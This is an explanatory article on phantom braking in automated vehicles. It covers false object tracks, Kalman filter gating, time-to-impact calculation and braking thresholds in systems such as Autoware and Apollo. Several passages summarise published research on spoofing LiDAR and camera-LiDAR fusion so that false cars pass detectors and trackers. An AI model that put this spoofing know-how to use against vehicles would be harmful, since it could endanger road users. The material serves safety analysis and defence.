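# False vehicle tracks, time-to-impact prediction and unnecessary emergency braking in automated driving

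## How an automated vehicle decides to brake

Phantom braking is braking by an automated function with no real obstacle to justify it. Errors in several parts of a vehicle's software can cause it, including false tracks. A track is the vehicle's running estimate of a nearby object's position, velocity and sometimes acceleration, updated with every new detection. A false track represents an object that is not there, or gives a real object a motion it does not have. If the software projects a false track a second or two ahead and predicts a collision, the vehicle may brake hard, even on an empty road.

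A false track can come from ordinary sensor error. An attacker can also create one, called an adversarial track, by feeding false readings to the sensors. How serious either kind is depends on how the vehicle uses sensor readings to decide whether to brake.

### From sensor reading to brake command

An automated car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a junction must decide whether to brake when an oncoming car starts to turn across its lane. *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), describes the software that usually makes such decisions as a chain of modules for detection, tracking, prediction, planning and control. Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, two large driving systems, follow this design and are convenient to test because their code is open source. The survey leaves out end-to-end systems, in which a single neural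 network turns sensor data into driving actions. Findings about tracks may not apply to such a network, because it may have no explicit tracks.

The decision to brake starts with raw sensor readings. A single camera records which direction an oncoming car is in but cannot measure its distance. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. In one scene from *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021), 238 of these points belong to a car 25 metres away. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed.

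A detector, now usually a neural network, turns the sensor readings into a list of boxes, each with a position, a size and a class such as car or pedestrian. The detector can report a box where there is no object (a false positive) or miss a real object (a false negative). Many vehicles also combine camera and LiDAR data, either before or after detection, so an error from one sensor reaches later stages only if the other sensor's data doesn't correct it.

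A box describes one instant, so a tracker has to link boxes over time to show that the oncoming car is moving, and in which direction. *multi_object_tracker*, a page of Autoware's documentation, describes the tracker's main purpose as assigning each object an identity and estimating its velocity. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts where the car should be at the next reading, compares the new boxes with that prediction, and moves the track part of the way towards the box that fits. The correction is larger when the prediction is less certain relative to the measurement.

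Before correcting a track, the tracker applies a test, called a gate, to check whether the new detection is close enough to the predicted position to belong to that track. The tracker that Hallyburton and colleagues built divides the gap between detection and prediction by the filter's uncertainty, and sets the limit so that about 99% of genuine detections should pass. A detection outside the limit does not change the track. The tracker outputs an identity, a position, a velocity and often an acceleration for every object.

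The prediction module extends each track into the future, in the simplest case by assuming that the object keeps its present speed or acceleration. From the predicted paths of the turning car and the vehicle itself, the software can calculate a time-to-impact, the time until the two collide if both move as predicted. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo uses a neural network for prediction only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lane layout, and it may make no prediction for an object that barely moves.

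The planner uses the predicted paths to choose the vehicle's own path and speed. Autoware splits this job between behaviour modules, which decide how to handle lane changes, junctions and stop lines, and motion modules, which work out the exact trajectory with some regard for comfort. A validation step then checks that the trajectory is safe. For the turning car, the planner might produce a trajectory that slows the vehicle from 10 to 4 metres per second over three seconds. The controller converts the trajectory into commands to the brakes, motor and steering.

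### One false detection, and several in a row

If the detector reports a turning car that isn't there, but only in a single reading, the false report has very little effect in most systems. A tracker normally holds a new track as tentative until more detections support it. By default, Autoware requires three measurements before it counts a track as confident, and it does not publish tentative tracks to the rest of the software. Its separate radar tracker also requires three. If no further detections arrive, the tracker deletes the track and the planner never receives it.

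MathWorks' *Joint Probabilistic Data Association Multi Object Tracker*, the manual for a widely used engineering tool, describes the same tentative stage, except that a detection which already carries a class confirms its track immediately. In a tracker with that setting, one such detection is enough to create a confirmed track even if it is false, though the track may not last long enough to affect the driving.

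At five readings a second, the rate that Hallyburton and colleagues used, the third measurement arrives only 0.4 seconds after the first. In one analysis, they inserted ten false clusters of LiDAR points into two seconds of recorded data, positioned to imitate a car speeding up towards the vehicle. The detector reported eight of the clusters, and the gate accepted all eight. This produced a track with a speed and a direction, and a predicted collision just over a second away. No vehicle braked, because the data were a recording. The result shows only that an ordinary gate can accept a consistent false sequence.

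A gate compares each new detection with the track's history. It doesn't independently check whether the object exists, so once false detections have established a history, further false detections that agree with it pass as easily as true ones. The filter that smooths out stray errors also fills the gaps between repeated ones. In Zhang and colleagues' account of how errors spread, tracking can turn an intermittent detection error into a continuous one, and prediction can turn an object at medium range into a conflict close to the vehicle. An object some distance away can therefore cause hard braking if its predicted path leads directly in front of the vehicle.

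These are expert judgements. Two specialists drew the diagram for each attack by hand and reconciled their versions, and 15 others reviewed some of the diagrams. The survey also cites contrary evidence from earlier work on misleading a predictor, in which sustaining the error over six consecutive readings proved much harder than producing it in one. Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting from it, which removes some of the jitter that such errors depend on.

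### Ordinary braking, emergency stops and AEB

"The car braked" can describe three different events in the software, and a false track does not lead to all of them in the same way.

Ordinary braking is part of the planner's trajectory. The planner accounts for comfort as well as safety, and if a false vehicle track disappears, the next trajectory can let the automated vehicle speed up again.

An emergency stop is a fallback for when something goes wrong, such as a planned trajectory failing validation. Autoware's *fail safe* documentation describes a comfortable stop and an emergency stop, and the software can switch from comfortable to emergency but not back. In an emergency stop, the car need not brake hard. Autoware's *mrm emergency stop operator* sets a default deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and limits how fast the braking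 may build up. With these settings, a car travelling at 10 metres per second takes nearly five seconds and about 28 metres to stop. An operator can configure a much harder stop.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard when it predicts an imminent collision. In an automated vehicle, it can run alongside the planner as a backup. The module described in Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* runs ten times a second and by default checks the vehicle's path for the next 1.5 seconds. It can identify obstacles from predicted objects, which are based on tracks, or directly from clusters of LiDAR points. If it detects a danger, it signals for an emergency stop.

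The module's test is a required distance to the nearest obstacle on the path. For an obstacle that moves in the same direction as the vehicle, the distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + m

where v is the vehicle's speed, t its response time, a its assumed deceleration, u the obstacle's speed, b the obstacle's assumed deceleration and m a fixed margin. If the obstacle is nearer than d, the vehicle should stop. With the default values (t of one second, a and b of 3 metres per second squared, m of 2 metres), a vehicle at 10 metres per second that follows a car at the same speed needs 12 metres. If the car ahead is stationary, it needs almost 29. Let a real car drive 14 metres ahead at the same speed. With the right speed in the software, nothing happens. With a false speed of zero for the same car in the same place, the module calls for an emergency stop. This is why the definition of a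 false track has to include real objects with a wrong motion.

The LiDAR route bypasses the tracker, including its tentative stage and gate. The module does its own filtering by discarding points too scattered or too low to be an obstacle and taking the median of recent speed estimates. Still, a false cluster could in principle stop the car without becoming a track. According to Autoware's documentation, detecting obstacles further away and assuming stronger braking help to avoid collisions but may also increase the number of unnecessary activations.

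### With a driver and without one

Most AEB on the road today is driver assistance. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a system that warns the driver, brakes if the driver has not, and adds force if the driver brakes too weakly. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, reports that 20 manufacturers now fit AEB to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States.

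The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the text now in force, treats needless braking as a defect in its own right. In its false-activation test, the car meets a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and the system may not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. The test covers one familiar cause of false braking on a dry track, but not a falsely detected car approaching at speed.

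A person at the wheel can override a needless stop, usually with the accelerator, but only after noticing that the road is clear. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving within set conditions, and there may be nobody at the wheel. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported in June 2026 that the US Department of Transportation had proposed to end the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. In a vehicle without controls, a false stop continues until the software drops the false track or a remote operator steps in. But an ADS tends to have more kinds of sensors than a family car with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which gives it more ways to check whether an object is real. It is unclear which of the two is more at risk from false tracks.

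### Where false tracks come from

Spoofing means sending a sensor false signals that it processes as real reflections or messages. LiDAR spoofing uses laser pulses to add points to the point cloud where there is no surface. Zhang and colleagues consider nearby objects especially hard to imitate against modern sensors, because a real object at close range returns so many points. Radar spoofing uses radio waves, and what it can achieve depends on how far the attacker's transmitter is from the vehicle.

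Physical objects can mislead an automated vehicle without a transmitter. In one experiment that the survey describes, objects around a parked car disturbed the LiDAR detections so much that the prediction software predicted the car would move, and the automated vehicle braked to yield to it. According to the survey, this would probably not work on Apollo, which would make no prediction for a stationary car.

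When vehicles exchange positions by radio, a false message can also create a track for a car that does not exist. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, list this as one of the weaknesses of automated driving.

Errors also occur without an attacker. Kim and Kaur list reflective surfaces, heavy rain, fog and snow as causes of inaccurate or disrupted LiDAR data, and any detector produces some false positives even in clear weather.

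### How often, and how would anyone know?

A false track does harm only if it makes the vehicle brake and the braking hurts a passenger or someone in the car behind. The frequency of dangerous stops is therefore the product of the number of false tracks per kilometre, the share of them that lead to hard braking, and the share of those stops that are dangerous. Even the regulator, NHTSA, lacks good figures. It asks the public for data on false-positive braking and on the risks of unexpected braking in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026 that proposes moving the AEB deadline from 2029 to 2031.

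Each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the product. Calculation shows which false tracks would imply an imminent collision, assuming the track already exists. Experiments on recorded sensor data show whether false detections survive a detector and a tracker, but not how braking would change what the sensors record next. Simulators include the braking but replace the sensors with models. Work with real sensors and vehicles tests whether the false readings are physically possible, mostly under favourable conditions. Road records contain stops in real traffic, but often lack the data that would show what the software was tracking. Tests of defences measure how many false tracks a check removes and how many tracks of real cars it also removes.

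## Calculating time-to-impact from a track

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 30 metres behind a car travelling at 10 metres per second. If both hold their speed, they collide in 3.0 seconds. If the car ahead is braking at 4 metres per second squared, they collide in 2.1 seconds, and the vehicle has to brake almost three times as hard to avoid the collision. LiDAR usually gives the software only a series of positions for the car ahead. The tracker has to infer speed and braking from how those positions change, so position errors of a few decimetres can change how hard the vehicle brakes.

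### One cycle of the Kalman filter

Hallyburton and colleagues' tracker estimates position, velocity and acceleration. The collision warning system in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) estimates the same three quantities in both the driving and sideways directions. In the driving direction, these are the gap r to the car ahead, the closing speed v and the closing acceleration a, which is positive when the closing speed is increasing. At every reading, the filter predicts, compares, gates and updates.

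To predict, it moves the old estimate forward by the interval T between readings:

r′ = r − v·T − ½a·T²,  v′ = v + a·T,  a′ = a

With a gap of 30 metres, a closing speed of 10 metres per second, no acceleration and five readings a second, the predicted gap is 28.0 metres. The filter also keeps a matrix P, which holds the uncertainty of each number and the way their errors go together. It becomes

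P′ = A·P·Aᵀ + Q

where A contains the three equations above. The uncertainty usually grows at this step, partly because an error of 1 metre per second in the speed turns into 0.2 metres of position error after 0.2 seconds. Q, the process noise, is an allowance for what the driver ahead might do that the equations leave out.

Tracking depends heavily on choosing that allowance well. Chiu, Prioletti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving*, set it by measuring how much objects in recorded drives accelerated, and they measured the detector's errors in the same way. When they replaced the measured values with defaults, their tracking score fell from 56.1 to 41.7 per cent. Their filter assumes constant speed, with no acceleration in its state, and treats every acceleration as noise.

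The tracker then compares the prediction with the new measurement. Suppose the detector measures a gap of 27.7 metres, 0.3 less than predicted. Engineers call this difference the innovation. Its expected spread combines the uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement. If their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.2 metres, the innovation has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36 metres. The 0.3-metre difference is less than one standard deviation, so the gate accepts the measurement.

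In the update, the filter moves its estimate towards the measurement by a fraction called the gain, which is the prediction's share of the total variance. Here the gain is 0.09/0.13, about 0.7, so the new estimate of the gap is 27.8 metres, and its standard deviation falls from 0.3 to 0.17. The filter also corrects the speed and the acceleration, although it has no measurements of them. If the measured gap is smaller than the predicted one, the vehicle is probably closing faster than estimated, and the filter uses P to calculate how much to correct each quantity.

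### What the gate accepts

The gate divides the innovation by its standard deviation and squares the result. If the filter's assumptions hold, the squared value follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. With one measured quantity, 99% of these values lie below 6.63. The square root of that limit is 2.58, so if the standard deviation is 1 metre, a 99% gate accepts errors of up to about 2.6 metres in either direction. With two measured quantities, the limit rises to 9.21, or about 3.0 standard deviations. Lecture slides from METU, a university in Ankara, describe this elliptical gate as the most common kind and give 3 standard deviations or more as the usual limit for simpler gates that check each axis separately.

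A 99% gate also rejects one genuine detection in a hundred, or one every 20 seconds per track at five readings a second. A tighter gate would reject more.

The gate's width in metres depends on the filter's uncertainty. A new track has a measured position but little information about speed. If its speed is uncertain by 10 metres per second (one standard deviation), its predicted position is uncertain by 2 metres after 0.2 seconds, and the gate accepts any detection within about 5 metres of that position. The gate is therefore least selective when a track is new, which is one reason trackers require several detections before confirming a track.

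Suppose a fault shifts the detections of a real car. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, a sudden jump of 5 metres fails the test by a wide margin. But if the same 5 metres build up over ten readings, half a metre at a time, every reading passes, because the filter moves its estimate after each accepted detection and begins to treat the drift as motion. In a filter that moves its position halfway to each new detection and corrects its speed in the usual proportion, the innovation never exceeds about 0.7 metres, ignoring noise. By the end, the track is 5 metres off and its estimated speed includes most of the drift's false 2.5 metres per second.

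Engineers cannot simply remove this weakness, because real cars produce the same pattern. After braking at 5 metres per second squared for 0.2 seconds, a car is only 0.1 metres from the position predicted by assuming constant speed. A filter that ignored small, consistent deviations would lose track of cars whenever they braked or turned.

Aircraft navigation has long had this problem. Lee and O'Laughlin, in *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, simulated a satellite signal whose error grew steadily while a Kalman filter combined it with data from the aircraft's motion sensors. When the error grew by 2 metres per second, it soon showed in the innovations, the differences between the measurements and the filter's predictions. At 0.2 metres per second or less, the innovations stayed within about one or two standard deviations because the filter treated the drift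 as real movement. The same mechanism applies to cars, but these speeds do not, because the aircraft filter updated every two and a half minutes and had much noisier measurements. One remedy in the study was to average the innovations over as long as 30 minutes, and detecting the slowest drift took about 25 minutes, but a road vehicle two seconds from a predicted collision has perhaps ten readings to average.

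The gate also distorts the statistics that engineers use to tune it. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) proves that accepted innovations have a smaller spread than all innovations, because the gate discards the largest. For a one-dimensional 99% gate, the paper's formula gives a variance about 7.5% too small. If the software keeps re-estimating its noise only from accepted readings, the gate may tighten, reject more good readings and tighten again. According to Or, the expected result is missed updates rather than extra false detections, so a tracker that tunes itself this way is more likely to lose a real car than to accept a false one. The proof assumes ideal conditions with no false detections.

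### Time-to-impact along a straight line

With a gap r between the bumpers and a constant closing speed v, the time-to-impact is

t = r/v

If the gap is constant or growing, the formula does not apply and the time counts as infinite. For the car 30 metres ahead and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, t is 3.0 seconds. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) traces the measure to the early 1970s, when researchers wanted a way to judge the danger of a road without waiting for crashes.

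If the closing speed itself changes at a constant rate a, the gap after t seconds is r − v·t − ½a·t². Setting this to zero and solving for t gives

t = (−v + √(v² + 2ar))/a

With a closing acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the time-to-impact is (−10 + √340)/4, or 2.1 seconds. The table shows the time-to-impact for other accelerations, with the same gap and closing speed.

| Closing acceleration (m/s²) | Time-to-impact (s) |
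|---|---|
| −2 | no collision |
| −1 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.9 |

In the top row, a is below −v²/(2r), here −1.7, so the number under the root is negative and the closing speed reaches zero before the gap does. Near this threshold, a small change in the estimated acceleration can create or remove a predicted collision, whereas at higher accelerations it only shifts the collision time by a few tenths of a second.

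The formula also needs a check on how long the acceleration can last. A car moving at 10 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared stops after 2.5 seconds. Beyond that time, the formula predicts that the car will reverse.

### Collisions in two dimensions

At a junction the other car does not stay in line with the vehicle, and the software has to find out whether the two will be in the same place at the same time. Eggert and Puphal (2023), in *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support*, use the time and distance of closest approach. Let Δx be the position of the other car relative to the vehicle and Δv its relative velocity, both as vectors. If neither changes speed or direction, they are closest at

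t = −(Δx·Δv)/|Δv|²

and their distance at that moment is

d = |Δx|·|sin θ|

where θ is the angle between Δx and Δv. Take a vehicle that drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second, and a second car that is 20 metres ahead and 15 metres to the right, crossing to the left at 8 metres per second. They are closest after 1.95 seconds, when their centres are 0.8 metres apart.

These formulas treat the cars as points. Two cars that are each 2 metres wide and 4.5 metres long always touch if their centres are less than 2 metres apart, and never touch if their centres are more than about 4.9 metres apart. At distances in between, whether they touch depends on the angle at which they meet. Contact also happens before the closest approach. In the example, the vehicle's front reaches the side of the crossing car after 1.7 seconds, about a quarter of a second earlier than the point formula gives.

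Behera and colleagues include the vehicles' length and width from the start. Their method calculates when the two vehicles would meet lengthwise and checks whether they would overlap sideways at that moment. It then calculates when they would meet sideways, checks for lengthwise overlap, and takes the earlier collision. It also rotates the other vehicle's dimensions and speed to account for a different heading. In 30 simulated scenarios with a lorry cutting in front of a car, the method identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, compared with 7 of 15 for an existing two-dimensional formula that does not account for heading. All 30 scenarios ended in a collision, so the test could not measure how often the method predicts a collision that doesn't happen.

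For crossing paths, some planners compare arrival times instead. A planning package on ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, finds the area that both vehicles will pass through and calculates the time gap between them there. It assumes that the automated vehicle keeps a constant speed and that the other car follows a predicted path. If the crossing car in the example were travelling at 12 metres per second instead of 8, it would clear the area 0.15 seconds before the automated vehicle arrived. The calculation predicts no collision, but a planner that requires a one-second margin would still have to react.

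The time-to-impact calculation depends on the heading. A heading error of 5° shifts the predicted path sideways by 20·sin 5°, or about 1.7 metres, after 20 metres of travel. Two 2-metre-wide cars passing each other in the middle of adjacent 3.5-metre lanes are 1.5 metres apart, so a 5° error in the wrong direction is enough to make the system predict a collision with an ordinary oncoming car.

Such an error is more likely when the other car is moving slowly. With 0.2 metres of noise in each position, a straight line fitted through five readings gives the sideways speed to within about 0.3 metres per second (one standard deviation). For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, that makes the heading uncertain by about 1.8°. At 5 metres per second the uncertainty is about 3.6°, and a 5° error is no longer unusual. Trackers can reduce this uncertainty by taking the heading from the shape of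 the detected box, but they then risk getting the direction backwards. Chiu and colleagues had to add a correction for detections with this fault.

### The weakness of estimated acceleration

Speed is the difference between positions, and acceleration is the difference between those differences. Each step amplifies the noise. If the software fits a curve with constant acceleration to n positions, taken T seconds apart and each with a random error of standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the estimated acceleration is

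σₐ = (σ/T²)·√(720/(n(n² − 1)(n² − 4)))

If σ is 0.2 metres and readings arrive five times a second, an acceleration estimated from five readings has an error of 2.7 metres per second squared, which is as much as many drivers use for firm braking. Using ten readings reduces the error to 0.44, but collecting them takes 1.8 seconds instead of 0.8.

If the car 30 metres ahead holds its speed exactly, the true time-to-impact is 3.0 seconds. With five readings, an estimate of closing acceleration that is one standard deviation too high gives 2.3 seconds, and an estimate that is too low by the same amount gives no collision. When a straight-line fit to the same readings is used to estimate speed, an error of one standard deviation in that speed changes the time-to-impact by only 0.1 seconds.

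A Kalman filter can hold the acceleration steadier than refitting a curve at each reading, because it assumes in advance that large values are rare, but it then reacts late when a real car brakes. Smoothing also causes a delay. Behera and colleagues calculated acceleration from successive speeds and averaged over ten values to remove the noise, which delayed the signal by about 0.25 seconds. They call this delay considerable for a time-to-collision measure, though it mattered little in a simulation where the vehicles accelerated at constant rates. Even so, in one sideswipe scenario their version with acceleration recognised the collision type about half a second later than the constant-speed version.

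When a track may be false, a predicted collision is therefore less trustworthy if it depends on acceleration. The false track at an intersection published by Hallyburton and colleagues, with an impact just over a second away, came from a tracker that assumes nearly constant acceleration.

### Longer predictions, larger errors

An error in speed shifts the predicted position by that error multiplied by the time ahead, and an error in acceleration shifts it by that error multiplied by half the square of the time ahead. The next table gives the resulting error in predicted position (one standard deviation) for the same sensor, which has 0.2 metres of noise and takes five readings a second.

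| Fitted motion | 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, 5 readings | 0.5 m | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |
| Constant speed, 10 readings | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| Constant acceleration, 5 readings | 2.6 m | 7.6 m | 15 m |
| Constant acceleration, 10 readings | 0.7 m | 1.8 m | 3.3 m |

Constant speed looks far better only because the table leaves out every source of error except sensor noise. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a constant-speed prediction is wrong by 1.5 metres after one second, 6 after two and 13.5 after three, however good the sensor. Including acceleration will lead to predictions of some collisions that never happen, but leaving it out will delay the prediction of some real ones.

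Eggert and Puphal instead model growing uncertainty by letting each car wander at random around its predicted path, so that the variance of its position increases in proportion to time. They then calculate how much the two cars' distributions of possible positions overlap. In the near future the distributions are narrow, so a predicted hit means a high probability of collision. They widen further ahead, and the probability falls even if their centres still meet.

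The two researchers, who work at a Honda research institute, prefer a third measure, based on survival analysis. It assigns each predicted moment an accident rate that rises as the cars get closer, and adds up the rates to find the probability of reaching that moment without an accident. They report that, in a small set of longitudinal and intersection scenarios, it detected crashes earlier than the other two measures and gave fewer false alarms in near misses.

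Shortening the prediction has a drawback too, because it can make the car brake too late. *Test Results of the Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB) Module in Real Life*, posted on an Autoware developer forum, describes a road test in which a car approached an obstacle at 10 km/h with the default settings. The module's predicted path was so short that the obstacle was already too close when it entered the path. The module called for an emergency stop, but the car hit the obstacle.

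### From predicted collision to braking

Time-to-impact alone does not determine how hard the vehicle must brake. To lose a closing speed v within a gap r, it needs a deceleration of

v²/(2r)

if the car ahead holds its speed. For the 30-metre gap this is 1.7 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. Now let the tracker report that the car ahead is braking at 4. That car would stop within 12.5 metres, so the vehicle has 42.5 metres in which to stop from 20 metres per second, and needs 4.7. Seen from five readings, an acceleration error of 4 is one and a half standard deviations. Delay raises the figure further, because the gap keeps shrinking until the brakes respond.

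Software turns such quantities into action with thresholds, and these differ a good deal. The warning system in Ma and colleagues shows red if the gap is smaller than

1.2·v + v²/(0.8g)

where v is the closing speed and g the acceleration of gravity. This allows 1.2 seconds for a reaction, followed by braking at 0.4 g. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second the limit is 24.8 metres, so a car 30 metres ahead gets a yellow light. If the tracker overestimates the closing speed by 1.4 metres per second, the light turns red.

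Autoware's emergency braking module requires a much stricter distance, which Autoware calls the RSS (responsibility-sensitive safety) distance. With the default values, this distance is 72 metres in the same situation. The module checks only 30 metres of path at this speed, so it would call for an emergency stop as soon as the car ahead came within that range. An operator can change the defaults, so whether a given false track causes an emergency stop depends at least as much on the settings as on the track.

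A fixed time limit is simpler. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) counts a traffic conflict when time-to-collision falls below 1.5 seconds, a limit taken from a US Federal Highway Administration model. The limit is used to compare the safety of roads and was not designed to trigger brakes. The example's times of 3.0 and 2.1 seconds are both too long to count as conflicts.

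Planners can also vary how strongly they respond. Autoware's run-out module, which handles objects that may enter the vehicle's path, finds where the predicted outlines of the vehicle and object intersect, compares their arrival times and chooses whether to do nothing, slow down or stop. Slowing down gives the tracker time to collect more readings, and a false track may disappear in the meantime. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, the documentation of a safety library, describes separate lengthwise and sideways checks for every object around the vehicle, so one false track can fail its check even if the software has tracked every real car correctly.

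A vehicle can also swerve instead of braking. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes √(2·2/5), or 0.9 seconds, whatever the closing speed. Braking at 7 metres per second squared has to begin v/(2·7) seconds before the predicted impact, where v is the closing speed. That is 0.7 seconds at 10 metres per second and 1.4 seconds at 20. Above about 12.5 metres per second, a vehicle can still steer clear when it is too late to stop, but it needs an empty space to steer into and relies on the same tracker to find one. Hallyburton and colleagues found in 2021 that Apollo could barely swerve, even when correct data showed a car heading straight for it.

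How sure must the planner be that the object exists before it brakes? Eggert and Puphal define risk as the likelihood of an event weighted by its severity, although their own formulas leave severity out. If a crash costs C and a needless stop costs F, braking is the better choice once the probability p of a real collision exceeds

F/(F + C)

If a crash is a hundred times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for braking is about a 1% chance that the track is real. A planner following this rule brakes for a track that is 99% likely to be false, and it is right to do so if the ratio is right. The ratio is difficult to set because a hard stop is far more dangerous with a lorry close behind than on an empty road, and a single fixed value ignores that difference.

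For cars outside the vehicle's path, Autoware's cruise planner instead checks only whether the predicted path with the highest confidence leads into the vehicle's own. It therefore ignores a less likely path even if that path would end in a severe crash. This makes it less prone to react to uncertain tracks, but does not help when the tracker reports a wrong track with high confidence.

### Fixed motion models and learned predictors

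All the formulas so far extend a track by a fixed rule, which lets an engineer calculate their errors beforehand, as in the tables above. However, they use no information about roads. A car following a bend towards the vehicle therefore appears to be on a collision course until it has finished turning, and a car waiting to turn left appears harmless until it moves.

A learned predictor is a neural network trained on recorded traffic. It takes the recent history of each track, often with the map and the other cars, and returns one or more likely paths. It can learn that cars usually stay in their lanes and give way to each other. If a false track heads across a kerb, the predictor might bend the path back into a lane and remove the predicted collision. It might also treat a slight false change of heading as the start of a turn and predict a collision that a constant-speed rule would not. No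 general formula gives the size of such errors in advance, so developers have to test for them. Eggert and Puphal raise a related objection, that networks trained on accident data to judge risk cannot recognise dangers missing from that data.

Current open-source systems mix the two approaches. Apollo reserves its neural network for special cases, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Autoware has moved further towards learning, but in its planner. Autoware 2.0 offers a choice between a rule-based planner, which is still the default, and the Diffusion Planner, a learned model that produces the trajectory. The learned planner can choose a trajectory without explicitly calculating time-to-impact, though the planning validator still runs afterwards.

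The collision measures that Behera and colleagues proposed in 2025 still use fixed rules, assuming either constant speed or constant acceleration. The researchers justify assuming constant acceleration by noting that heavy lorries change their acceleration slowly. This argument is weaker for passenger cars, and it does not apply to false tracks, which have no mass to limit how abruptly they can appear to accelerate.

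## Experiments on recorded sensor data

Researchers usually start with recordings when they test whether false detections can get past a working detector and tracker. They take camera images and LiDAR scans from an ordinary drive, add or shift some of the data, and run the software on the result. The sensor noise and surrounding traffic are real, and researchers can repeat the same two seconds thousands of times with small changes. Hallyburton and colleagues used KITTI, a public collection of matched camera and LiDAR recordings with the true position of every car marked.

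### Why one image leaves the distance open

A single camera cannot measure distance because a small car nearby and a large one further away can fill the same part of an image. The box that a detector draws around a car in the image corresponds to a pyramid in space with its tip at the camera, and the car could be anywhere inside it. Software that combines camera and LiDAR data uses the LiDAR points inside the pyramid to find the distance. False LiDAR points inside a real car's pyramid are therefore consistent with the image at any distance.

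False LiDAR points are much more effective when they agree with the camera image. When Hallyburton and colleagues added false points without regard to the image, three detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data generally reported a false car in fewer than 5% of attempts. A fourth did so much more often, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even on unaltered data. When the false points were in line with a real car, all seven detectors in the large-scale test were vulnerable. For nearly every car between 15 and 60 metres away, at least one variant of the false points produced a false detection, although one detector was somewhat less vulnerable beyond 40 metres.

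The researchers ran more than 75 million variants in total and counted a car as vulnerable if at least one of its variants worked. The result therefore applies to an attacker who happens to get everything right, and a single attempt would succeed less often.

In some detectors, the false car also replaces the real one. The detector in the tracking experiments allows only one object per pyramid, so it loses the real car when it accepts the false points. In one scene, it placed a car several metres from its true position, although there were less than a tenth as many false points as real ones.

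### The car at the intersection

The researchers' first tracking experiment produced the false track already described, with impact predicted just over a second after the last reading. They chose a scene they describe as a large intersection where the cars are initially standing still, with a real car 35 metres away. The ten false clusters started behind this car and approached at increasing speed over two seconds.

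The detector reported eight of the ten and the gate accepted all eight, although the researchers had adjusted neither to make this happen.

How fast would a real car have to be to do this? If it starts from rest and covers 35 metres in 3.1 seconds (two seconds of readings and about 1.1 seconds of prediction), it needs an acceleration of

2·35/3.1² = 7.3 metres per second squared

At that rate a car reaches 100 km/h in 3.8 seconds. The published description does not specify some of the inputs, so the table covers different values for them.

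| Assumption | Distance the false car covers | Implied acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts 35 m away | 35 m | 7.3 |
| Same, but contact occurs when the 5 m cars touch | 30 m | 6.2 |
| Starts 5 m behind the real car | 40 m | 8.3 |
| Starts 35 m away, automated vehicle pulls forward at 2 m/s² | 25 m | 5.3 |

All four values are high for a car leaving a junction, but none is impossible. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks on trajectory prediction, puts the maximum acceleration of a top sports car at about 10 metres per second squared. A limit at that level would accept this track, while a limit of 5 would reject it under every assumption in the table.

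Recorded traffic is little help in choosing the limit. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) calculated the range of normal acceleration in three public datasets as the mean plus or minus three standard deviations. The upper bound was 1.5 metres per second squared in NGSIM, a highway dataset, and 2.6 and 9.9 in the urban datasets nuScenes and Apolloscape. The false car's acceleration would have exceeded the first two bounds but not the third. Cao, Xiao and colleagues point out that the largest single value in nuScenes is more than 20, which is twice what the sports car can manage. They add that acceleration is hard to estimate from positions recorded only twice a second, so such values are probably estimation errors.

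A check that runs in the vehicle has the same problem. Suppose the limit is 5 and a real car pulls away at 2. An estimate from five readings has an error of 2.7, as calculated earlier, so noise alone would push about 13% of the estimates over the limit. With ten readings this would almost never happen, but collecting them takes 1.8 seconds. By then the false car is little more than a second from impact, so the check becomes reliable at about the time the vehicle has to decide whether to brake.

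A limit on acceleration would still be worth having, because a false car would then approach more slowly. A car accelerating at 3 metres per second squared needs 4.8 seconds to cover 35 metres. After two seconds of readings, the predicted impact would be 2.8 seconds away instead of 1.1, which leaves time for more readings or gentle braking.

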